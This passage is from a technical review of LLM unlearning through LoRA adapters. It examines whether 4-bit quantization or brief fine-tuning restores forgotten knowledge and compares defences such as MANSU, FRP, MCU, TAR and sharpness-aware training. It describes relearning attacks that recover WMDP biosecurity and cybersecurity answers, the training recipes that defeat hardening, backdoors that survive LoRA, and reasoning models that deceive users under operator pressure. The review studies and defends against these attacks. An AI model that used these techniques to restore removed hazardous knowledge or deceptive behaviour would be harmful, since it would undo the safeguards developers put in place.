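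But the models trained without adapters didn't recover the forgotten text either. Their verbatim scores stayed at zero or fell after 4-bit quantization, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw rises of 18 to 66 points on the same books. Since quantization didn't reverse the unlearning even without adapters, this experiment can't show that adapters prevent that reversal.

The adapters mostly improved general usefulness after quantization. The largest gain was 7.9 points on the retain set, for NPO with the retain loss. With gradient ascent and the retain loss, however, the quantized models with and without adapters ended up about equal, and the adapter version lost fewer points only because it started with fewer. The adapter versions also had lower privacy leakage at 4 bits, which Abitante and colleagues highlight, but most of that difference was already there at full precision.

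Models with adapters sometimes forgot much less of the news articles than models without them. After NPO with the retain loss, the verbatim score was 46.4 with an adapter and 26.9 without one. At 4 bits, the scores were 37.8 and 23.9. The gradient ascent models forgot almost none of the news, with or without adapters, so quantization had little to restore.

### Why the experiments disagree

In a third experiment, quantization did not restore the forgotten knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, using plain gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 78.9% to 0.0% and stayed there after 4-bit quantization. The model's internal activity didn't move back towards the original's either. Yet brief fine-tuning on the forgotten data restored accuracy to 78.2%, so the model hadn't permanently lost the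 knowledge.

This result conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' than it appears to, because their plain gradient ascent also stayed at zero. The Yi-6B model had probably collapsed, because accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2% in a neighbouring run with a slightly lower learning rate. Although the learning rate of 0.000006 was small, a hundred rounds could have moved many weights into new quantization cells.

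Collapse can't explain Abitante and colleagues' results, because their models still worked. They may have used a higher learning rate for full-parameter training than Zhang and colleagues' 0.00001, but they don't report it. The quantizers may also have differed. At 8 bits, the original model's verbatim score on the news fell from 58.4 to 40.8 in Zhang and colleagues' test but rose slightly, from 56.9 to 57.4, in Abitante and colleagues'. Abitante and colleagues' quantizer therefore seems to have been more accurate, perhaps because smaller groups of weights shared each step size. That would make the steps smaller, and smaller steps erase less of an update.

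*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a larger replication, also found little recovery when it tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. It used NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. The typical weight change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between levels.

These models regained less knowledge after quantization than they should have if changes below the step simply vanished, which would have restored nearly all of it. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the original Llama model answered 76.3% correctly. Gradient ascent lowered this to 26.0%, and quantization raised it only to 31.0%. Gradient ascent had also badly damaged the model in general. NPO left a working model, but its accuracy fell from 44.3% to 42.3% after quantization. The largest rise for any method on either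 model was 13.3 points, by Qwen on the cybersecurity questions.

Sadhu and colleagues nonetheless say their results confirm that forgotten knowledge returns. Their text reports a recovery of 6 to 7 points for every gradient-based method, but their results table shows no recovery above 5.7 for gradient ascent and several values of zero or less. The table fits the calculation with evenly spread weights better. Even if only 0.1% to 2% of eight billion weights jump to a new level, that is roughly 10 to 170 million weights, which may be enough to carry much of the forgetting.

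The experiments suggest that 4-bit quantization can recover forgotten knowledge, but not reliably. Nobody seems to have varied the learning rate, the length of training and the fineness of the quantization grid one at a time. Doing so would show when to expect Zhang and colleagues' result.

### Later defences

Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, first finds the layers that contribute most to the forgotten answers, then trains only the parts of those layers that matter little for the retain set. After training, it enlarges any weight change smaller than NF4's narrowest gap to the size of that gap.

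On Llama, this lowered biosecurity accuracy to 43.0% at full precision and 39.0% after quantization, with a small loss of general knowledge. On Qwen, the forgetting survived quantization but was limited: the quantized model still answered 58.1% of questions correctly, compared with 80.3% originally.

The paper claims that the minimum size guarantees that each change survives quantization, but the proof holds only if the change is at least as large as the weight's cell. Most NF4 cells are wider than the narrowest one, so some changes could still disappear. The minimum may not be essential, because when Sadhu and colleagues left it out, quantization lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points instead of 4.0.

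MANSU wouldn't suit a developer who wants to ship a small adapter. Enlarging the entries of $BA$ one by one generally produces a matrix that no longer has low rank, so the developer would have to send the whole fused model or a much bigger file.

Other recent methods aim for forgetting that tolerates small disturbances in general. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights near which the forgetting loss changes little, so that rounding does less harm. Its method perturbs only about 0.1% of the parameters. On the MUSE news articles, it improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with SURE.

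*KUDA* (2026) changes a model's internal representations of the forgotten material. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, quantizing to 8 or 4 bits didn't consistently recover that material on MUSE or WMDP, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. MASC, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), had more mixed results. On the news articles, quantization raised its verbatim score by 4.7 points to 5.8 and its knowledge score by 9.4 points to 28.8. Both are below Zhang and colleagues' scores for the quantized retrained reference, so the increase isn't evidence that a lot of hidden knowledge came back.

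### The order of fusing and quantizing

A holder who receives the original weights and a separate forgetting adapter can combine them with quantization in three ways. Writing $M$ for the adapter's update, the resulting weights are

$$Q(W_0+M),\qquad Q(W_0)+M,\qquad Q\big(Q(W_0)+M\big).$$

The first fuses the adapter into the model and then quantizes the result. The second quantizes the original model and keeps the adapter separate at higher precision. The third fuses the adapter into an already quantized model and rounds the result again. Zhang and colleagues' example, which has a 4-bit step of 25, shows how differently the three treat the same update.

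| Order | The adapter adds 10 to each weight | The adapter adds 13 to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse, then quantize | 40% of weights move by 25 | 52% of weights move by 25 |
| Quantize, keep the adapter separate | Every weight changes by 10 | Every weight changes by 13 |
| Fuse into the quantized model | No weight changes | Every weight moves by 25 |

The first row again assumes evenly spread weights. In the third row, every weight starts exactly on a multiple of 25, in the middle of its cell, so rounding removes updates smaller than half a step and nearly doubles those slightly larger. If all of the adapter's changes are below half a step, the holder ends up with the quantized original and all the knowledge it still has. Software that calculates a new step after adding the update would shift the grid a little, so these results would hold only approximately.

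With the second order, rounding can't erase the forgetting because it never touches the adapter. The adapter does run on slightly different weights from those it was trained on, which could weaken it. A developer can avoid this mismatch by training the adapter on the quantized model, as QLoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, does for other tasks. But as with any separate adapter, a holder can leave it off and get the original model, here in quantized form. For the Harry Potter model, that quantized original has a verbatim score of 85.3.

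Abitante and colleagues tested only the first order, and there appear to be no published tests of the other two with forgetting adapters. The third deserves a test because a careless holder could easily use it by accident. Someone with a small computer may download a 4-bit copy of the original model, fuse the developer's adapter into it to avoid the extra computation, and see no error. A developer who publishes only the adapter can't control this. They could instead fuse and quantize the model themselves, check the 4-bit version on questions from the forget set, and publish that file for people with small machines.

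## How little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back?

Someone who has only the fused model can't leave the adapter off or subtract it, but they can train the model further. Relearning means recovering forgotten knowledge by briefly fine-tuning an unlearned model. In one experiment, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten text restored 85% of the lost accuracy. In others, training on text that contained none of the forgotten answers was enough to bring the knowledge back. However, a model that barely changes under some training settings can recover most of its forgotten knowledge under others.

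### What the holder has to train on

Relearning experiments differ mainly in the text that they give the holder:

- part of the forget set, such as a few leaked records out of many
- related public text, such as encyclopedia articles on the same subject that don't contain the answers
- retain data, the text on which the model should keep working
- unrelated text, such as the documents a company needs for its own application

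Someone who has the model and wants the removed knowledge back will look for text close to what the developer removed. A careless user is more likely to fine-tune on retain data or unrelated text, so experiments with such data also show whether the knowledge could return by accident.

In the nine-weight model, fine-tuning restores the forgotten answer only by teaching it again. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second and third questions never use the first column of the fused matrix, so training on them leaves the first answer lost. Training on the first question and its answer brings the 1 back. But the retrained reference is the same matrix and would learn the answer just as fast, so this isn't recovery.

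Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to real models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Training on retain data can't change a weight whose input stays near zero on that data. But nearly every weight in a language model matters somewhat for both the forget set and the retain set, so training on one changes weights that matter for the other.

### The first experiments

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can relearn facts that are missing from the relearning text. (This is not the Hu behind LoRA.) They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget 200 question-answer pairs about ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author they picked one book, then fine-tuned the model on pairs that didn't mention it.

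One prompt was a request for the famous books of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After relearning on pairs that named only one of his other books, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

This kind of attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been short, and less often when it had gone further. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps for every unlearned model, perhaps because the model began to memorize the few examples it was training on.

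In a second test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material and then used unlearning to remove the subject. When they fine-tuned the model again on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it could produce the name Hermione Granger again. This shows that unlearning had hidden the name. It is weaker evidence that information from the first fine-tuning text survived, because Llama-2-7B could almost certainly produce the name before that fine-tuning, and so could a reference model retrained without the text.

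Fine-tuning on public text also brought knowledge back. General information about the main characters, written by GPT-4, restored memorized sentences from one of the novels. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues collected public articles related to 15 of the questions and had a GPT model write background paragraphs that didn't contain the answers. In one example with Zephyr-7B, GPT-4 rated the model's answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after relearning on two public articles. The rating measures how relevant an answer is to the question, so a highly rated answer may still be wrong.

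*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other papers from 2024, by Łucki and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, also found that unlearning doesn't withstand this kind of attack. Deeb and Roger split the forget set into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other. The developer unlearns both parts, then the attacker fine-tunes the model on one and tests it on the other. Facts recovered from the second part can't have come from the fine-tuning text, which partly makes up for the lack of a retrained reference. Xiao and colleagues cite recovery rates above 88% from Deeb and Roger's paper.

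*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work by Bakman and colleagues in which a single step of fine-tuning could recover forgotten knowledge.

### How much text it takes

Xu and colleagues varied the kind and amount of text used for relearning. They used the same Yi-6B model as in their quantization test, where relearning on the whole forget set had raised accuracy from 0.0% to nearly the original 78.9%. The forget set consisted of research-paper abstracts and computer code.

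The table shows a second series of runs. The amounts are percentages of the forget set's size, and the scores measure accuracy on the forgotten text.

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored 85% of the lost accuracy. Even if the model had learned that tenth perfectly, this would explain only about 10 points of the 67-point gain. Small amounts of retain data or unrelated text did almost nothing, but amounts equal to the forget set restored 96% and 83% of the lost accuracy, respectively.

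These figures probably overstate how much hidden knowledge returned. The unlearned Yi-6B had very likely collapsed, so some of the gain comes from the model regaining its ability to write. Even a model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would predict many of their words correctly, because much of the text is routine. Xu and colleagues didn't apply the same relearning to a model retrained without the forgotten documents, so it is unclear how much of the 65.7% after unrelated training depends on having seen them.

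Some relearned models did better than the original. After a gentler round of unlearning with NPO and a drift penalty, relearning on the forget set raised accuracy to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have reorganized the model's representations in a useful way. A simpler explanation is that relearning gave the model extra training on the text used to test it.

### When the accuracy doesn't return

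Xu and colleagues sort forgetting by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set also drops sharply, and reversible if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level. A developer wants forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

The learning rate used for unlearning strongly affected how much knowledge relearning recovered. After 100 requests with gradient ascent at a rate of 0.000005, Yi-6B scored 9.1% on the forget set, and relearning raised this to 80.0%. At 0.00003, it scored 0.0%, and relearning on the whole forget set raised this to only 2.1%. But the forgetting lasted because the model no longer worked, as shown by its 1.8% accuracy on the retain set.

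With RMU at the higher rate, relearning had a less extreme effect, raising accuracy from 2.3% to 45.5% on the forget set and from 5.1% to 56.8% on the retain set. The model became fairly useful again but did not regain everything it had forgotten, even though the training text came from the forget set.

Xu and colleagues found what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse in only one set-up. It combined gradient ascent and a retain loss with WAGLE, a method that restricts training to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set was 37.8%. Relearning on retain data raised it to 46.9%, a recovery rate of 22%. In another run at a higher learning rate, relearning on unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%, a recovery rate of 7%. The unlearning had also lowered the two models' accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 and 14.1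 points.

These runs used no text from the forget set for relearning, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to bring the knowledge back. The WAGLE results are reasonable evidence of protection against careless holders, but an unwilling holder with a few of the forgotten documents might recover much more.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict recovery without running an attack. They measured how far unlearning had moved each layer's average activity along the two directions in which the original model's activity varied most. On Yi-6B, the average distance was about 10 for the models that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

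The threshold differs between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 33.9 after aggressive gradient ascent and regained only 0.2% accuracy. Qwen3-14B had a larger distance, 40.4, and returned to 77.0%. A developer would have to test relearning on each kind of model to know which distances are safe.

### The same treatment for a retrained reference

Chen and colleagues ran the control that Xu and colleagues' experiments lack. They used several methods to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 of TOFU's fictional authors, then applied the same relearning to each unlearned model and to the retrained reference.

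The score is extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. The tester gives the model more and more of the answer's opening until it reproduces the rest exactly. A score of 0.7 means the model needed about the first 30% of the answer. The table shows the scores after one pass over each kind of text.

| Model | Before relearning | Retain data | Forget set | Both |
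|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.033 | 0.392 | 0.104 | 0.486 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.082 | 0.271 | 0.315 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 0.096 | 0.285 | 0.164 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

Fine-tuning on the retain data raised the gradient ascent model's score from 0.033 to 0.392, even though that data contained nothing about the forgotten authors and didn't raise the reference's score. The model had been useless for any task, so the training also restored its ability to write. But the reference writes well and scores only 0.059, so fluency can't explain the 0.392. The knowledge must have survived in the gradient ascent model even when it looked broken.

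For gradient ascent and NPO, fine-tuning on retain data recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than fine-tuning on the forget set did. This is probably because the retain set has 3,600 question-answer pairs and the forget set has only 400, so one pass over the retain set gives the model far more training steps.

The comparison with the reference model becomes more important as training goes on. After one pass, the reference model's score had risen by only 0.008. After ten passes over both sets, it had risen by 0.305, because the model had learned about the authors from the text. An NPO model's score rose by 0.735 over the same ten passes, from 0.085 to 0.820. New learning could therefore account for about two fifths of that gain, which leaves 0.430 as evidence of recovery.

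On WMDP, Chen and colleagues used the original Zephyr-7B in place of the missing reference. Training it on the retain data lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions slightly, from 44.6% to 43.0%, so the data doesn't seem to teach the answers. The same training raised the RMU-unlearned version's accuracy from 27.0% to 42.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. A careless holder could restore this much accuracy by training the model on harmless text.

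### How much the recipe matters

Chen and colleagues varied the attack on a second RMU model, which started with an extraction strength of 0.035. One pass over the retain set raised this only to 0.039, whereas the first RMU model had reached 0.291. One pass over the forget set had no real effect either. Both sets together raised the score to 0.461, while the reference stayed at 0.068. Someone who had tested the two sets only separately would have thought this model was safe.

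The learning rate made a similar difference. The table gives the scores after one pass over both sets.

| Learning rate | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

Halving the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000005 almost completely stopped fine-tuning from recovering the RMU model's forgotten knowledge. Fine-tuning at very high learning rates also recovered less, because it damaged the model overall.

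The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter as much. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain stochastic gradient descent left the RMU model at 0.035. AdamW, a common choice for language models, damaged the model and reached only 0.134. Adagrad reached 0.597 with the same data and learning rate, and the model stayed as useful as before.

These differences matter more to a developer than to an unwilling holder, who can try several recipes and keep the model that does best on a few questions with known answers. A developer who tries one recipe and sees no recovery may have chosen a bad attack. Chen and colleagues therefore disregard any setting in which none of the unlearned models recovers.

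FRP, the last row of the earlier table, is the paper's own method. It sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero, choosing weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It resisted relearning better than the other methods, but ten passes over both sets still raised its score to 0.752. FRP also reduced general usefulness from the reference's 0.593 to 0.408. Setting scattered weights to zero is generally a high-rank change, so a developer couldn't ship FRP as a small adapter.

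Chen and colleagues use FRP to argue that the choice of weights matters more than the total size of the change. Random noise added to Qwen2.5-14B moved the weights almost as far as FRP did, but lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions by only about two points. Across 30 working TOFU models, a score for how selectively the update had targeted weights (rank correlation −0.78) predicted resistance to relearning much better than distance did (−0.36), so a developer can't make a forgetting adapter durable just by scaling it up.

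### Which changes come back first

Xiao and colleagues, in a separate paper from the one on representation-guided adapters, offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and found its principal components, the directions in which the activity varies. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

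Gradient ascent changed the model's activity mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were smaller but survived relearning better.

Their theoretical analysis treats the model as approximately linear, which is reasonable for small weight changes. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, the squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ relearning steps, the share of that change which training has reversed is

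$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose 100 steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component. A component with a hundredth of the variance would then have recovered only 2.3%, and would need 10,000 steps to reach 90%. The argument assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant components as the forget set, so it applies best to closely related text.

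Relearning is slow to reverse changes along minor components, so one possible defence is to make the model forget along them. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activity and the strongest components from the model's representations before computing the unlearning loss. This makes the training signal come mainly from the minor components.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with two base methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, which changes the output of certain layers so it no longer resembles the original. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. In a test like Deeb and Roger's, they fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set and measured recovery on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

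| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| RMU, MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 87% |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 82% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% |

MCU alone helped only a little, which is evidence against the idea that minor components are the main missing factor. It helped much more when added to CIR. The best combination finished at 31.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 65.1 for the original model. This result is much better than most in this area, but an attacker could still try other recipes or train for longer.

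### Does low rank make reversal easier?

A small adapter may be enough to reverse unlearning that was itself delivered as an adapter. If the forgetting adapter changed a matrix by $M=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, another adapter of the same rank can represent $-M$ exactly, so an exact reversal needs no more parameters than the forgetting adapter has. Full-parameter unlearning can produce a change of much higher rank, which no rank-8 adapter could cancel exactly.

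But training may not find that reversal, as the toy case shows. Suppose a holder adds a new adapter to the fused matrix, with $B$ at zero and $A=(0.5,\ 0.3,\ -0.2)$, and trains only $B$ on the first question. Its first entry has to reach 2 to produce the right answer, because $2\times0.5=1$. The update is then

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&-0.4\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

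The first answer is back, but the other two answers now have errors in their first position. Training $A$ as well wouldn't remove the errors, since the first question gives no information about the second and third entries of $A$. The holder has to train on the retained questions too, to push those entries to zero and reverse the unlearning exactly. Training all nine weights on the first question alone would have changed only the first entry and caused no errors.

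Someone who holds the model only needs it to answer the forgotten questions, which doesn't require reversing the unlearning exactly. Hu and colleagues relearned with low-rank adapters in their TOFU and Harry Potter tests, after unlearning with what appears to have been ordinary fine-tuning. If that unlearning changed all the weights, low-rank relearning can undo much of a full-rank change. Knowing that an exact low-rank reversal exists may therefore help little in practice.

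*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, January 2026), a study of backdoors, suggests that an update's strength and direction matter more than its rank. A backdoor is a hidden association, such as a rare word that makes a classifier give an attacker's chosen label. Luong and Chen ask why LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often leaves backdoors in place, when full fine-tuning removes at least some of them.

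They consider a matrix $W+s\,\Delta W$, where $W$ contains the backdoor and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's update. If $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the largest singular values of the two, the correct label wins once the scale $s$ exceeds

$$s^*=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{clean}}-\rho_{\text{trigger}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor relative to $\sigma_W$, $\rho_{\text{clean}}$ measures how strongly the update favours correct labels, and $\rho_{\text{trigger}}$ limits how much the trigger can disturb that preference. The result requires $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to be the backdoor's actual strength or an upper limit on it, but the printed assumption makes it a lower limit.

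The rank doesn't appear in the formula. Luong and Chen found that in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far below those of the original weights. If $\sigma_W$ is 100 times $\sigma_\Delta$, $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.1 and the difference in the denominator is 0.5, the adapter would have to be 20 times stronger. Their remedy, RoRA, trains the adapter to learn more of the clean task, keeps it away from the original weights' main directions, and increases its scale after training.

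The same reasoning could make a forgetting adapter easy to reverse. Because the original weights already hold the knowledge, a relearning adapter only has to overpower the forgetting update. If that update is also a LoRA adapter, it is probably as weak as the relearning adapter. This extends Luong and Chen's argument about backdoors to unlearning, so it is still a hypothesis.

If RMU works like a backdoor, as Dang and colleagues suggest, a careless holder who fine-tunes on unrelated text with LoRA might disturb the forgetting less than one who trains every weight. An unwilling holder with some of the forgotten text can train directly against the forgetting, so low rank would hinder them less.

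Ataee and Triantafillou trained forgetting adapters on seven matrices in every layer and measured how much the model's sensitivity to small weight changes shifted for different kinds of text. On Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, RMU shifted sensitivity by 7.1% for the forget set, 6.0% for related text the model should keep, and 0.2% for general text. Fine-tuning on related text might therefore affect many of the weights responsible for the forgetting. Two other methods, ATU and RSV, shifted sensitivity for the forget set by only 0.03%, so a low score after relearning would mean little unless the developer had first checked that these adapters caused any forgetting.

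To test whether using an adapter makes unlearning easier to reverse, an experimenter would need two copies of one model, unlearned with the same loss to the same score, one through an adapter and the other by training every weight. The experimenter would then fine-tune both copies and a retrained reference model with several relearning recipes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues made this comparison, so their results show that unlearning is often easy to reverse, but not whether an adapter makes it easier.

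## Does fusing or hardening the adapter stop relearning?

Fusing a forgetting adapter into the model hardly slows relearning. In the most direct comparison so far, a fused model's forgetting survived fine-tuning on ten examples but was gone after twenty-five. Hardening works better against attacks the developer prepares for, but a higher learning rate or a few more examples can defeat it, and it often makes the model less useful.

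### Ten examples and twenty-five

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained rank-16 adapters to remove a habit from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 below). When the operator instructs these models to keep the user happy, they often agree with a false statement that they would correct if asked neutrally. The adapter is meant to stop this without removing knowledge of the right answer, so the results may not carry over exactly to forgotten facts.

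The basic method records a model's answer to a neutral question and trains the model to give the same answer under pressure. Tang and Khanna ask each new question three times and measure how often at least one of the answers asserts the user's false claim. The adapter lowered this rate from 71.1% to 1.1% on QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% on R1.

To reverse the change, they fine-tuned on the model's old deceptive answers, one example per step. Ten examples raised the rate to 65.2% when they continued training QwQ's separate adapter, but to only 2.2% in one run and 3.3% in another when they first fused the adapter and trained a new one on top. With twenty-five examples, the fused model reached 88.3%, well above the original.

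The delay probably comes from the attack's different starting point and has little to do with fusing. A fused model computes the same thing as the original weights with a frozen adapter, so a fresh adapter would receive practically the same training signal on either. But a fresh adapter begins with $B$ at zero, so its first steps barely change the weights, while the old adapter's matrices had already grown. Someone with only the fused model could make up for the slow start by raising the learning rate or training every weight.

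The ten examples were also a rather weak test of QwQ. Seven of them showed a different kind of deception, mostly from prompts that assign the model a persona, while nearly all the test questions were about agreeing with users. Another separate adapter, trained on a different mix of data, also largely survived these ten examples, with rates of 2.6% and 18.3% in two runs, but ten examples of agreeing with users raised its rate to 79.9%. Tang and Khanna report no such test of the fused model without hardening.

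Some of the returning deception was newly learned. When Tang and Khanna trained the original models on the same ten examples, QwQ became deceptive on 44% of the questions where it had not been before, and R1 on 31%. The unlearned R1 rose to 82.5%, so most of its gain looks like recovery. It is less clear how much of the unlearned QwQ's rise to 65.2% was recovery, and the questions used to test the original models were presumably harder to corrupt.

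A bigger adapter didn't help. With rank 64, ten examples brought QwQ back to 82.4%. With a rank-16 adapter trained on the whole forget set instead of 500 examples, the figure was 72.9%. In an early layer, the direction that separates pressured from neutral prompts was almost unchanged after unlearning, but near the end of the network, the average activity along that direction had switched sign. These measurements suggest that relearning still worked because the adapter left the models' representation of pressure in place and added a late correction that a few training steps could cancel.

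A careless holder would have done little damage here. After 100 training steps on honest answers to related questions, the rates were 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, rehearses the attack while the developer is still training. Tang and Khanna adapted it to their task. At each step, the software takes the current weights $\theta$ and runs $K$ steps of relearning on them, which gives attacked weights $\theta_K$. It then adds the loss on honest answers, measured at those attacked weights, to the ordinary objective:

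$$L_{\text{hardened}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda_{\text{tr}}\,L_{\text{honest}}(\theta_K).$$

They used $K=16$ and $\lambda_{\text{tr}}=4$. The software computes the gradient at $\theta_K$ and applies it directly to $\theta$, as TAR does. This approximates the exact gradient, which would require tracing how every simulated step depends on $\theta$. Even with this approximation, each training step takes ten times as much computation.

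In the nine-weight model, suppose an attacker trains on the first question with a learning rate of 0.1, so that each step closes a tenth of the gap between the first entry and its correct value of 1. If the entry starts at 0, ten steps raise it to 0.65. A developer who expects those ten steps can lower the entry to −1.87 beforehand, so that the attack ends at 0. But starting from −1.87, twenty-five steps raise the entry to 0.79, and ten steps at three times the learning rate raise it to 0.92.

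Tang and Khanna's real models followed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the hardened models, with their adapters still separate, gave in to the user.

| Attack | Learning rate | QwQ | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 10 examples | 0.0001 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| 10 examples | 0.0002 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| 10 examples | 0.0003 | 72.9 | 49.5 |
| 25 examples | 0.0001 | 85.7 | 24.3 |
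| 50 examples | 0.0001 | not tested | 67.0 |

The simulated attacker used a learning rate of 0.0001. Hardening gave good protection at that rate, some at twice that rate, and little at three times. With twenty-five examples, QwQ ended at 85.7% with or without hardening, while R1 ended at 24.3% with it and 56.3% without. Doubling the number of simulated steps didn't stop QwQ from losing its protection.

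Training against learning rates of both 0.0001 and 0.0003 reduced the damage from the faster attack to 37.7% on QwQ and 32.0% on R1. TAR's default simulated attacker, which takes four steps of plain gradient descent, gave no useful protection, since training on ten examples brought R1 back to 82.5%. Fusing didn't add protection to hardened models. Training a fresh rank-64 adapter on the fused weights with ten examples raised the rate to 3.7% on QwQ and 19.4% on R1.

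Hardening barely lowered scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Tang and Khanna found harm when they tested whether the models still used their instructions. Compared with an unhardened adapter trained on the same examples, hardening lowered QwQ's compliance with harmless formatting rules from 89.4% to 70.6%, and R1's from 64.2% to 45.0%. The number of secrets QwQ kept, such as a planned surprise party, fell from 20 of 30 to 2. R1 improved from 5 to 12, but the original R1 had kept 28.

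This side effect may be specific to the task, because the unwanted behaviour depends on the same instructions that carry the harmless requests. An adapter trained to forget facts might instead damage neighbouring facts. Tang and Khanna haven't combined hardening with their gentler method, PACT, which preserves most of the models' use of context but is undone by ten examples.

### Flattening the loss around the weights

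Simulating many steps is expensive, so Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, simulate a single push. They apply sharpness-aware minimization, a method that other researchers developed to help models perform better on new data. It looks for weights at which the forgetting loss stays low even after the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

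The number $\rho$ limits the size of the push. For a small push, the worst direction is the one in which the loss rises fastest, so the software can calculate it from the gradient instead of searching for it. The forgetting part then becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert.$$

The second term penalizes a steep loss. If the surface around the unlearned weights is flat, a short relearning run should have less effect.

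Fan and colleagues write this objective for a model's parameters in general, not for an adapter. A developer could apply it to $A$ and $B$ alone, but the simulated push would then cover only the weight changes those two matrices can produce. An attacker who trains all the weights can move them in many more directions.

They started with a Zephyr-7B model that had been trained with NPO to forget WMDP's biosecurity material. One pass over 20 to 60 of the forgotten examples restored its harmful answers. They report that sharpness-aware training and several related smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and also helped against prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

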